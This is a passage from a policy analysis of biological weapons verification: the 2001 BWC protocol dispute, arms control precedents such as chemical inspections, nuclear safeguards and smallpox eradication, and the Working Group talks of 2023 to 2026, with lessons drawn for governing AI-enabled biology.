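Pearson and colleagues answered the American statement section by section. Their best reply concerns the number of facilities. Under the protocol, states would declare only the most relevant sites, and according to national surveys there were 30 to 50 of these in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries. They add that the United States had itself successfully pressed for fewer biodefence and production sites to be declared, so it could hardly complain that the declarations would be incomplete.

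This answers the claim that the task was unmanageable, but not the worry that a cheating state would use an undeclared site. For undeclared sites, supporters had to rely on investigations, which another state could request if it had grounds for suspicion. They also argued that Washington was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the alternative was the Convention alone, which left states to judge compliance from press reports and intelligence estimates. Such estimates tend to assume the worst, and Pearson and colleagues cite historical research showing that mistaken beliefs about an enemy had led governments to start biological programmes before 1945.

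Evidence from the trilateral visits partly supports each side of this dispute. Mahley claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would yield no useful, accurate or complete information. Yet in Russia, inspectors with much less access found buildings and equipment that did not fit their supposed purpose. A programme with tens of thousands of staff is hard to disguise from inspectors who can visit its sites. But Kelly, who wanted verification to succeed, doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. The protocol would probably have made a large programme riskier and more expensive to hide, but made little difference to a small one.

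The supporters had fewer arguments about secrecy that would satisfy a government determined to protect its secrets. Pearson and colleagues consider the safeguards in the text adequate, and Evans Medical's experience gives their view some support. But no safeguard could have made inspection compatible with keeping a biodefence project entirely secret.

### Who else opposed the protocol

The United States was the only government to reject the text, and its decision angered both friends and rivals. New Zealand's disarmament minister called it "a serious setback", according to Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001). The same day, India's ambassador still expressed confidence that the group would finish its work (Sood, 2001). Some Americans also disagreed with the policy. James Leonard, a former ambassador, had told Congress that completing the protocol would make the United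 States safer even though the text was imperfect (International Information Programs, 2001).

It is less clear how close the other states were to agreement. Pearson and colleagues count more than 50 of about 55 participating states as having accepted Tóth's text as the basis for a decision, which is a weaker commitment than being ready to sign. Rissanen notes that China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya and Pakistan had resisted the move to Tóth's text earlier that year, then became some of the keenest advocates of reopening the talks after the United States ended them. This advocacy is weak evidence that they would have accepted a protocol, since a government can easily call for one when it knows it will not have to accept it. Nobody can now tell whether China or Russia would have ratified the protocol.

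At a review conference that November, the American delegation publicly accused several states of having secret programmes. Less than two hours before the scheduled close, it proposed to terminate the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and hold annual meetings instead. The conference adjourned for a year. When the parties returned in 2002, they settled for annual discussions without negotiating powers. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, although *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article published after the American decision, pointed out that the group's mandate had no time limit.

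A senior American official told the Washington File (2001), a government news service, that the real problem was states that had signed the Convention and were lying about their compliance. This fairly described the Soviet case, but the alternatives the United States proposed, such as national criminal laws, codes of conduct for scientists and tighter export controls, were better suited to countering terrorism and would not have exposed a lying government either. Dando and Whitby still expect any serious strengthening of the Convention to need declarations, visits and inspections, though they think it unlikely to happen soon.

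### Yearly reports

Without a protocol, the confidence-building measures remain the main way states regularly exchange information about compliance. Participation has grown, but even when submissions reached a record 113, many parties did not report. Many reports are open only to other governments, so independent scientists cannot compare them with published research.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how truthful they are. No one checks them, and a state that omits a sensitive project, as the United States apparently did before 2001, still counts as having taken part. Kelly found that the section on past weapons programmes had too little detail to show how large a programme had been or whether it had really ended. A similar yearly report on AI and biology might be useful as a source of contacts and a record of official claims, but it would not reassure a government that already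 suspected its rival of lying.

### The complaints of 2022

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and it used both of the Convention's procedures for suspected violations to pursue the claim. The laboratories had received American help under a programme that grew out of the effort to secure the Soviet Union's weapons and materials, so Russia was basing its accusation on cooperation meant to reduce the biological threat. The United States and Ukraine described the work as public health research, and the United Nations' disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

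Russia first requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V, which took place in Geneva in August and September 2022. It was only the second in the Convention's history. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Twelve states submitted their views, and nine found that the evidence did not support the accusation, while China and Vietnam considered it inconclusive. The 2022 meeting also ended without an agreed finding.

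Russia then filed the first ever complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the proposal would have failed even if no country had a veto.

The Council's scepticism was reasonable because Russia's evidence was weak. But the procedures would also have been poorly suited to a well-founded complaint, because neither provides a standing body of experts who could visit a laboratory and report what they found. Governments had to judge from the statements of the countries in the dispute, and mostly sided with the one they already trusted. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be open to the same abuse unless participants agreed beforehand on what evidence an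 accusation requires. The following month the Convention's parties created the Working Group to consider verification again.

### How much the norm constrains

On an optimistic reading, the norm against possessing biological weapons has mostly held. No government today says it has them, wants them or would be entitled to use them. Before 1969 the United States had an acknowledged programme, and many parties to the Geneva Protocol had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Russia dropped its reservation during the trilateral process.

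On the pessimistic reading, the number of known violators is a poor guide to the actual number if exposure takes as much luck or force as it did in the Soviet and Iraqi cases. Outsiders learned of the Soviet programme through an accident and defectors. Iraq, which had signed the Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, admitted its programme after losing a war and facing years of unusually intrusive inspections. In 2021 the US State Department assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

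States' restraint is hard to attribute to the norm, because many governments may see little use for biological weapons, as Nixon did. The Soviet case is more informative because Soviet leaders clearly wanted them. The Convention did not stop their programme, but it forced them to hide it behind a civilian front, and a government cannot openly deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having or show it off to allies. The norm therefore seems to have limited what states could do with biological weapons more than it limited secret work on them.

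A pledge not to use AI in state weapons programmes would probably have much the same effect. It would make open pursuit of such weapons harder to defend, but after the Soviet experience, American officials have good reason to discount a pledge they cannot verify.

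## Other agreements between rivals

Rivals have also cooperated in ways that do not rely on trusting each other to give up a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox during the Cold War, and both Russia and the United States later let inspectors into their chemical plants. The table compares five such cases and two current negotiations.

| Case | What states share or ban | What others can check | What disclosure risks | Effect of hostility | Use for AI and biology |
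|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997** | Ban on chemical weapons | Declared stocks and plants; in theory, any suspected site | Trade and military secrets | Inspections continue, but some members have cheated | Oversight of synthesis companies |
| **Nuclear safeguards** | Ban on diverting civilian material to weapons | Amounts of uranium and plutonium | Mainly commercial secrets | Survived the Cold War | Poor fit for models, partial fit for chips |
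| **Smallpox eradication, 1959–1980** | Vaccine, money and staff | Whether cases still occur | Very little | Survived the Cold War | Joint work on outbreaks |
| **Nuclear weapon locks, 1960s** | The idea of a coded lock | Nothing | How weapons work | Unaffected, since the gift needed no follow-up | Sharing simple safeguards |
| **Threat reduction, from 1991** | Money and equipment to secure or dismantle weapons sites | Work that the donor pays for | Secrets of weapons sites | Largely ended in Russia by 2015 | Help for third countries |
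| **Autonomous weapons talks** | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Military software | Talks continue without a mandate for a treaty | A warning about consensus |
| **Pandemic Agreement** | Pathogen samples, genetic data and vaccines, once in force | Still in dispute | Loss of bargaining power | The United States has left the WHO | Rules on access to biological data |

### Inspecting the chemical industry

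The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for a biological ban with verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it with nuclear safeguards as one of the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI. Members declare any weapons they hold and any plants that make, process or use certain chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit about 240 of these plants in a normal year and compare what they find with the declarations. They also monitored the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023.

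Chemical companies tolerated inspection partly because they had helped to limit it. Routine inspections focus mainly on the declared plant rather than the rest of the site. The main American industry association advised the negotiators and later urged the Senate to ratify the treaty, while American drug companies turned against the biological protocol. An agreement that affects AI developers or DNA suppliers would probably work better if they helped design the checks.

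The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member may demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a similar demand in return. The United States prepared for such a demand in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, despite the treaty.

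The Chemical Weapons Convention's record against cheating is mixed. Routine inspections can confirm that a country's declaration is accurate without showing that it is complete. In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance, but no government demanded an inspection in Russia. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

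Even so, the OPCW had staff who could investigate, and its members could act on the findings by majority vote. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 despite Russia's opposition. The Biological Weapons Convention had nothing comparable when Russia made its accusations in 2022.

The routine part of the chemical system would transfer fairly well to synthesis screening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons are a strong analogy for controls on AI chips. Synthetic DNA is arguably a closer parallel, because DNA suppliers also sell a specialised product to customers whose purposes they can check. But chemical rules depend on quantity, and living organisms can multiply, so a regulator can learn little about an order's danger from its size.

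### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards depend on bookkeeping. The operator of a civilian plant records its uranium or plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the records against their own measurements. They then calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If more material is missing than measurement error can explain, that suggests someone has removed it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well.

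The IAEA tries to verify that a state's nuclear declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish. Iraq had a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared activities, and after inspectors uncovered it in 1991, the IAEA sought wider access to undeclared sites.

The great powers accepted this system partly because it applied mainly to other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of these works argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

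Governments trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists have a similar shared interest, and could pursue it without inspecting each other's armed forces. But the nuclear bargain caused lasting resentment among states that it treated as second-class, and a biosecurity agreement that reserved the best biological tools for a few countries would probably do the same.

War on the Rocks questions whether the history of nuclear agreements gives grounds for optimism about AI. Some of those agreements relied on rough equality and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. This is a good reason to doubt that rivals will limit their most capable general models, but the argument is much weaker for biosecurity, because a lead in AI would not keep a pandemic out of the leading country.

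### Models and fissile material

The IAEA can account for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because anyone who removes some leaves less behind. The same method would not work for AI models, which advocates of AI controls often compare with fissile material. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inspector could find every declared model in its place while a terrorist group ran a copy. If the developer has already published the weights, guarding the original does not prevent others from obtaining a copy.

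AI inspectors also have no equivalent of the radiation detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards. No comparable method can reliably predict what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to understand models by examining their inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

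Chips are a better match for fissile material because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones, but they emit no radiation that would reveal them at a border. Hatz reports one researcher's argument that verifying an AI agreement might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on hardware and prepare in advance. That is plausible for the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips, but not for many biological AI tools.

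Hatz replies to critics that an analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because it shows which policies would not work. In this case it suggests that a biosecurity agreement should rely on synthesis screening more than on counting models.

### Cooperation without inspection

The campaign against smallpox began with a Soviet proposal to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States contributed money and many specialists, including D. A. Henderson, who led the intensified campaign from its start in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

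Several features made this easier than arms control. Both governments benefited, since a case anywhere could start a new outbreak. The vaccine was old technology, so sharing it gave away nothing of military value. Field teams could also tell whether their work was succeeding because the disease was easy to recognise.

Soviet cooperation on smallpox eradication revealed little about the country's other intentions. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later described Soviet work to turn the same disease into a weapon. Collaboration on disease surveillance between the United States and China could save lives, but neither government could treat it as evidence that the other has no biological weapons programme.

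After the smallpox eradication campaign, the United States and Russia each kept a stock of the virus in a single high-security laboratory, and WHO teams have regularly visited both. The teams check safety, not military purpose, which makes the visits easier to accept. The United States' withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026 weakens the basis for continuing visits to its laboratory.

Nuclear weapon locks are an even simpler case. In the early 1960s the United States was fitting some of its weapons with devices that prevented detonation without a code. An American defence official described the idea publicly in 1962, partly so that Soviet officials would adopt it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so the United States gained from making its enemy's weapons safer. It did not need to verify that the Soviet Union used the idea well, because Soviet leaders also wanted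 to keep control of their weapons.

Sharing safety technology becomes harder as the technology becomes more complicated. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, he found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. A government can explain the principle of a weapon lock in a speech, but its engineers would have to learn about the other country's weapon to help install one.

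Closer cooperation can be fragile, as it has been between the United States and China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that both countries were eager to work together on nuclear science after the political opening of the early 1970s. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories began in the 1990s but ended within a few years amid American allegations of Chinese espionage. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

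AI developers could share some safeguards as the United States shared the idea of the lock. For example, a company could publish its procedure for deciding which researchers may use a model for sensitive biology. Helping a rival's engineers build filters against dangerous requests would be riskier, because the work could reveal weaknesses in both companies' models.

### Paying to secure weapons sites

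After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure or destroy much of what Soviet weapons programmes had left behind, through an effort called Cooperative Threat Reduction. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) explains that in the 1990s many strong supporters of binding treaties decided that such projects and voluntary transparency could reduce shared nuclear threats faster. The projects also gave the United States a form of verification, because its officials could insist on seeing the work they were paying for.

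The approach worked best where the host government did not want to keep the weapons. Kazakhstan had inherited one of the largest Soviet biological weapons plants, at Stepnogorsk, and allowed American-funded contractors to dismantle it. Russia accepted help at many civilian institutes but, as with the trilateral visits, not at its military biological sites. It let the main agreement with the United States lapse in 2013, and most of the remaining nuclear security work ended after it annexed Crimea the following year.

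A wider effort, the Global Partnership, has continued without Russia. The Group of Eight, which then included Russia, started it in 2002 with a plan to spend $20 billion over ten years. The partnership now has 31 members and has provided more than $25 billion in assistance, some of it for biological security. Donors can thus keep helping willing countries after relations with a former partner have collapsed.

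Unlike Russia in the 1990s, China today does not need American money and would be unlikely to admit American contractors to sensitive laboratories. More realistically, China and the United States could each pay for screening software and staff training at small DNA suppliers in third countries, without having to run a joint programme. They would need to publish enough about the work to make accusations like those Russia made about Ukrainian laboratories less believable.

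### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval, show how much current rivalries affect negotiations on AI. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Campaigners wanted the parties to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

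The parties' review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a weaker result. Anews reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*, adds that Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block a negotiating mandate.

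The United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Biological Weapons Convention is a mixed precedent because VEREX's technical work led to negotiations but not a protocol.

States that want a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither of the resulting treaties. Their absence may be tolerable if a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon or reduce its use by other armies. It would be a much greater problem for biosecurity norms, because the United States and China produce most of the leading AI models.

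In 1995 the parties in the same forum agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely deployed them. The ban was narrow and did not cover other military lasers. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents was also narrow, concerning only human control of nuclear weapons. A promise not to use AI to design biological weapons would be similarly limited, whereas a general limit on military AI would meet much the same opposition as the proposed rules on autonomous weapons.

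### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from this material. Negotiators met again in November 2026 without finishing, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

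The main dispute is over what users of the data must promise. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to sequences, while developing countries fear they would then be unable to make companies share the benefits. A country that uploads a sequence gives up its bargaining power at once because it cannot recall the copies, just as a developer cannot recall published model weights.

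In September, negotiators were also still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegations saw their positions converging. The Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, published his account, but delegates from developed countries also told the network that the atmosphere was calm.

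Whether users of genetic sequence data can remain anonymous matters for AI because developers train biological tools on that data. A register of users would help developing countries claim benefits and could help authorities notice suspicious interest in dangerous pathogens. Scientists who rely on open data would have reason to object, since registration could slow research in an emergency. The negotiators are mainly arguing about vaccines and money, but they are also deciding this biosecurity question.

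American withdrawal makes the agreement less useful, even if the other countries complete it, because the United States has a very large pharmaceutical industry and would have no duty under the agreement to share vaccines or data. The delay comes from a dispute mainly between richer and poorer countries, not from the American withdrawal, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not resolve it.

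### What the failures would add

Treaties leave scholars much more to study, including texts, archives and organisations, than talks that failed early or never began. Lists of precedents therefore tend to make cooperation look easier than it is, and can also mislead readers about its causes.

Suppose rivals attempt 50 agreements and reach ten, and scientists from both sides know each other well in eight of those ten. Someone who studied only the successes might conclude that scientific contacts were important. But if such contacts also exist in 32 of the 40 failures, the success rate is 20 per cent both with them (8 of 40) and without them (2 of 10), so they make no difference.

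Coe and Vaynman reduce the problem by starting from the absence of agreements and examining failed attempts. They find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory. Between the world wars, the most successful limits were on the construction of large warships, which governments could check through espionage. A small laboratory or a model on a private server would be much harder to observe by either method.

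Political willingness also biases the lessons drawn from past treaties. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter, and that they do not seem open to one today. Every successful treaty was negotiated when the governments involved were willing, so its inspection rules may have contributed less to its success than it appears.

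The literature on AI has a similar bias. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some scholars who think this history has little to offer. That choice may partly explain the review's favourable assessment of the nuclear analogy, although Hatz also records many criticisms of it. Hatz also acknowledges that nuclear technology is a single case, so nobody can tell from it what would have happened under different policies.

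In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The Chinese government could see an American proposal to stop developers from publishing the weights of capable models in much the same way, since Chinese companies depend more on open publication than American ones do. The proposal would have a better chance if it also placed a comparable burden on American companies, such as independent tests of their closed models for biological risk.

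## Negotiations to strengthen the Convention, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been negotiating how to strengthen it. The talks could create the Convention's first permanent scientific advisory body, which could study AI, though AI is not their main subject. They also show what the United States, China, Russia and others will accept when any one of them can block the result.

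### The mandate and the consensus rule

The Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group in December 2022 and gave it 60 working days over four years. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), is to recommend measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

- cooperation and assistance for peaceful biology under Article X
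- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and policies to implement the Convention
- help for countries that a violation has put in danger, under Article VII
- the Convention's organisation and finances.

The conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, known as mechanisms. The science mechanism would review new developments and advise the parties on them. The cooperation mechanism would help countries obtain training, equipment and money for peaceful biology. The promise of a cooperation mechanism was key to reaching consensus in 2022, and negotiators have since kept the texts on the two bodies closely matched so that neither looks more important.

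The Working Group operates by consensus, so one state party can block a text. The group can only recommend measures, which a conference of the parties must then adopt, so each state has two chances to block them. The Convention's rules allow votes, but a vote would be unprecedented, and most governments hesitate to call one because they could be in the minority next time. Voting would also be of limited use for AI norms, because a major power that lost could ignore the result.

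Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the Convention's meetings since 2006 and publishes them through CBW Events. He separates his opinions from his account of the proceedings, but negotiators do much of their bargaining in private.

### Russia's objection in December 2024

In 2024 the Working Group's Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, proposed that the parties create the two mechanisms early, at a special conference in 2025, while the Working Group continued to discuss verification and other topics. Negotiators expected to work on his proposal late into the night of 12 December, but a Russian objection ended the talks, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024).

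The dispute was about paragraph 16 of the 2022 decision, which requires the Working Group to adopt its report by consensus "at the completion of its work". Paragraphs 18 and 19 provide for its recommendations on the mechanisms but set no date. Russia argued that paragraph 16 also applied to the mechanisms, which would mean that the parties could not adopt them until the Working Group had finished all seven topics.

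The wording leaves room for Russia's interpretation, but Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, rejected that interpretation. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists a joint paper in which 39 states set out their own. The 39 included the United States and every EU member except Austria, but not China or India. Delegates also asked why Russia had not raised the point earlier. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints a speech in which Meyer, who was furious, warned that the delay would cause the mechanisms to be "born old".

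Four days after the objection, the head of Russia's delegation, Vorontsov (2024), in *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov*, still called for a scientific advisory committee, along with a binding protocol on all the Convention's articles with an effective verification mechanism. He also repeated Russia's accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Russia may have insisted on a single package because it feared that other governments would lose interest in a protocol once they had the mechanisms they wanted, or it may simply have wanted to obstruct the negotiations.

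### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The Working Group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that the December session ended with no final report and with about half of the draft agreed. It singles out Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

Agreement came faster in 2026. Negotiators highlight text in green when they have agreed on it in a formal meeting and in yellow when they have agreed on it only informally. The highlighted share of the text rose from about 60 to 75 per cent during the February session, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). It had reached 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

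These percentages make a deal look closer than it is, because they measure the length of the agreed text and not its difficulty. In August, Meyer set aside some of the hardest questions, including whether the new bodies must decide by consensus and what powers the Convention's annual meeting should have, so that other work could continue. Agreement on each passage is also provisional, and states may abandon it if the whole text fails. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm wording that negotiators had accepted in informal talks.

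The August session also showed that rivals can still draft text together, though the matter was minor and nobody had much to lose. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Russia proposed deleting a paragraph that partly repeated another on the science body's meetings. The United States agreed, Germany objected, China supported a way to keep the content, and Russia supplied wording that everyone accepted.

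### Positions on verification

The table summarises the positions that each government or group has taken, mostly in the sessions of 2026.

| | Verification | Transfers and cooperation | Other priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Focus on Articles I and II; doubts about "legally-binding" | Reports on cooperation should be optional; opposes funding from outside the states parties | Yearly scientific reports; no reference to regional or gender balance |
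| **China** | Favoured reopening the protocol talks after 2001 | Negotiated alongside Cuba, Iran and Belarus | Recognition of the Tianjin guidelines for scientists |
| **Russia** | Binding protocol on all articles | Objects to observers, including donors, speaking at meetings | Yearly declarations of military biological work abroad |
| **EU and its members** | The Netherlands led the search for a compromise | France, Germany and Italy negotiated alongside the United States; the Netherlands wants the EU to be able to donate | France and Germany want yearly scientific reports |
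| **India** | Equal treatment of all parties | Drafted compromises with Norway | Balance between attracting donors and checking sources of money |
| **Iran** | Favoured reopening the protocol talks after 2001 | Reports on cooperation should be compulsory | All scientific advice should pass through a body open to every party |

The parties clearly agree that the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification. Under the October 2025 draft, the group would consider inspections, remote monitoring, compulsory declarations, investigations of alleged violations, and whether the Convention needs its own organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless the parties held a special conference sooner. This would begin another round of talks on verification, so the parties are unlikely to have a working inspection system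 before the 2030s.

The delegations disagree about what the group should try to verify. In February the United States proposed focusing on Article I, which bans biological weapons, and Article II, which requires states to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the right to peaceful exchange under Article X. If Article X were included, a country might accuse an exporter of violating the Convention by refusing to sell it laboratory equipment.

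The American proposal would give inspectors a clearer task by leaving out Article X, since states have never agreed on how much exchange that article requires. But it would also leave out Article III, the ban on helping others to acquire biological weapons, which may be the article most relevant to published AI models. Other delegations pointed out that the Convention contains prohibitions beyond those in Articles I and II.

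By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on almost all the points the new group would cover, using compromise wording based on Article I. They had not settled whether the group's measures could be legally binding. Some delegations argue that only binding measures can be effective, while others would add voluntary measures to a binding core. Voluntary measures would be easier for the United States to accept, but a government with a secret programme could decline to take part.

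### The dispute over transfers

Exporting countries insist on their right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon. Importing countries argue that refusing to sell goods for peaceful use violates Article X, and some say the same of economic sanctions, which they call unilateral coercive measures. They also object to the Australia Group, through which exporters coordinate their controls.

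Both sides can cite earlier decisions. According to the October 2025 draft, six review conferences said states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers, and three of those six also called for effective national export controls. For decades the parties have endorsed both principles without deciding which should prevail when they conflict.

India and Norway led a small group on the issue in August 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, India's delegate said that the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany were on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The Working Group then agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers after the drafters reworded it to recall what earlier conferences had said, which allowed both sides to accept it without changing their positions.

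The parties could not agree on how the cooperation mechanism should handle complaints. Under the compromise text, the mechanism's advisory group "should" produce a factual report on cooperation. The United States wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will". The choice of verb matters because importing countries could use a compulsory report to build an official record of refused exports. Cuba also wanted the text to refer to "obstacles" instead of "challenges".

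States also disagree over funding for the cooperation mechanism. India pointed out that the original plan relied on compulsory contributions, which negotiators replaced with voluntary ones in search of consensus. In August the United States objected to accepting money from donors that are not states parties, such as the EU. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute on its own if the EU could not. If little money arrives, developing countries will gain less than they expected from the bargain that made the science mechanism possible.

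The same dispute could affect norms for AI, because a country denied access to an advanced biological AI tool could also invoke Article X. Rules for such tools would probably meet less resistance if they let vetted scientists in every country apply for access than if they excluded whole countries.

### How the science mechanism would work

The International Science Council (2025) argues that the parties have depended too much on temporary panels and occasional contributions from national delegations for scientific advice. A permanent body would help countries with few experts most. The texts discussed in 2026 would have it work roughly as follows:

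1. The Review Conference sets broad themes and appoints a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, whom governments nominate but who serve as individuals.
2. A larger Review Group, open to experts from every state party, meets in Geneva for four days a year to discuss those themes and any topics the parties add.
3. If a subject needs closer study, the parties can create a temporary working group for a limited period. Its first meeting requires 60 days' notice, but the members can agree to meet sooner.
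4. The Reporting Committee prepares reports, which go to the parties through the Review Group.
5. The parties receive a report every year, and the Review Conference considers a compilation every five years.

The arrangement for reports resolved one of the main disputes of the August session. Russia wanted the Review Conference to consider the reports, and the United Kingdom replied that saving up five years of advice would seriously undermine its value. The next day, a small group led by Pakistan worked out the compromise, which did not mention the Convention's annual meeting. The role of that meeting is still in dispute, and Russian objections to observers' participation have limited it to procedural business since 2022.

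The mechanism could study AI even if the final text does not name it. Its draft mandate covers scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention, and the words "including inter alia" before the list of areas mean that others can be added. Meyer opened the August session by citing the use of AI to design new viruses, and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. Guthrie's accounts of the 2026 sessions mention no objection to studying AI. But if choosing topics requires consensus, one government could still keep a particular AI question off the agenda.

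The mechanism would probably be too slow to warn of a specific new model. If a developer released a worrying biological design tool in January 2028, the parties would have to approve a temporary group, the experts would need up to 60 days to convene and more time to study the tool, and their findings might have to wait for the Review Group's yearly meeting. That could easily take most of a year. By recent estimates, open-weight models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

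A slow process is less of a problem for lasting questions, such as how much AI helps novices or which kinds of biological tool need safeguards. Governments now depend largely on studies by American organisations and on developers' tests of their own models. A finding that American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed on would be harder for any of those governments to dismiss. But the mechanism would have no inspectors and no power to demand access to a model, so it would rely on published evidence and whatever governments and companies chose to provide.

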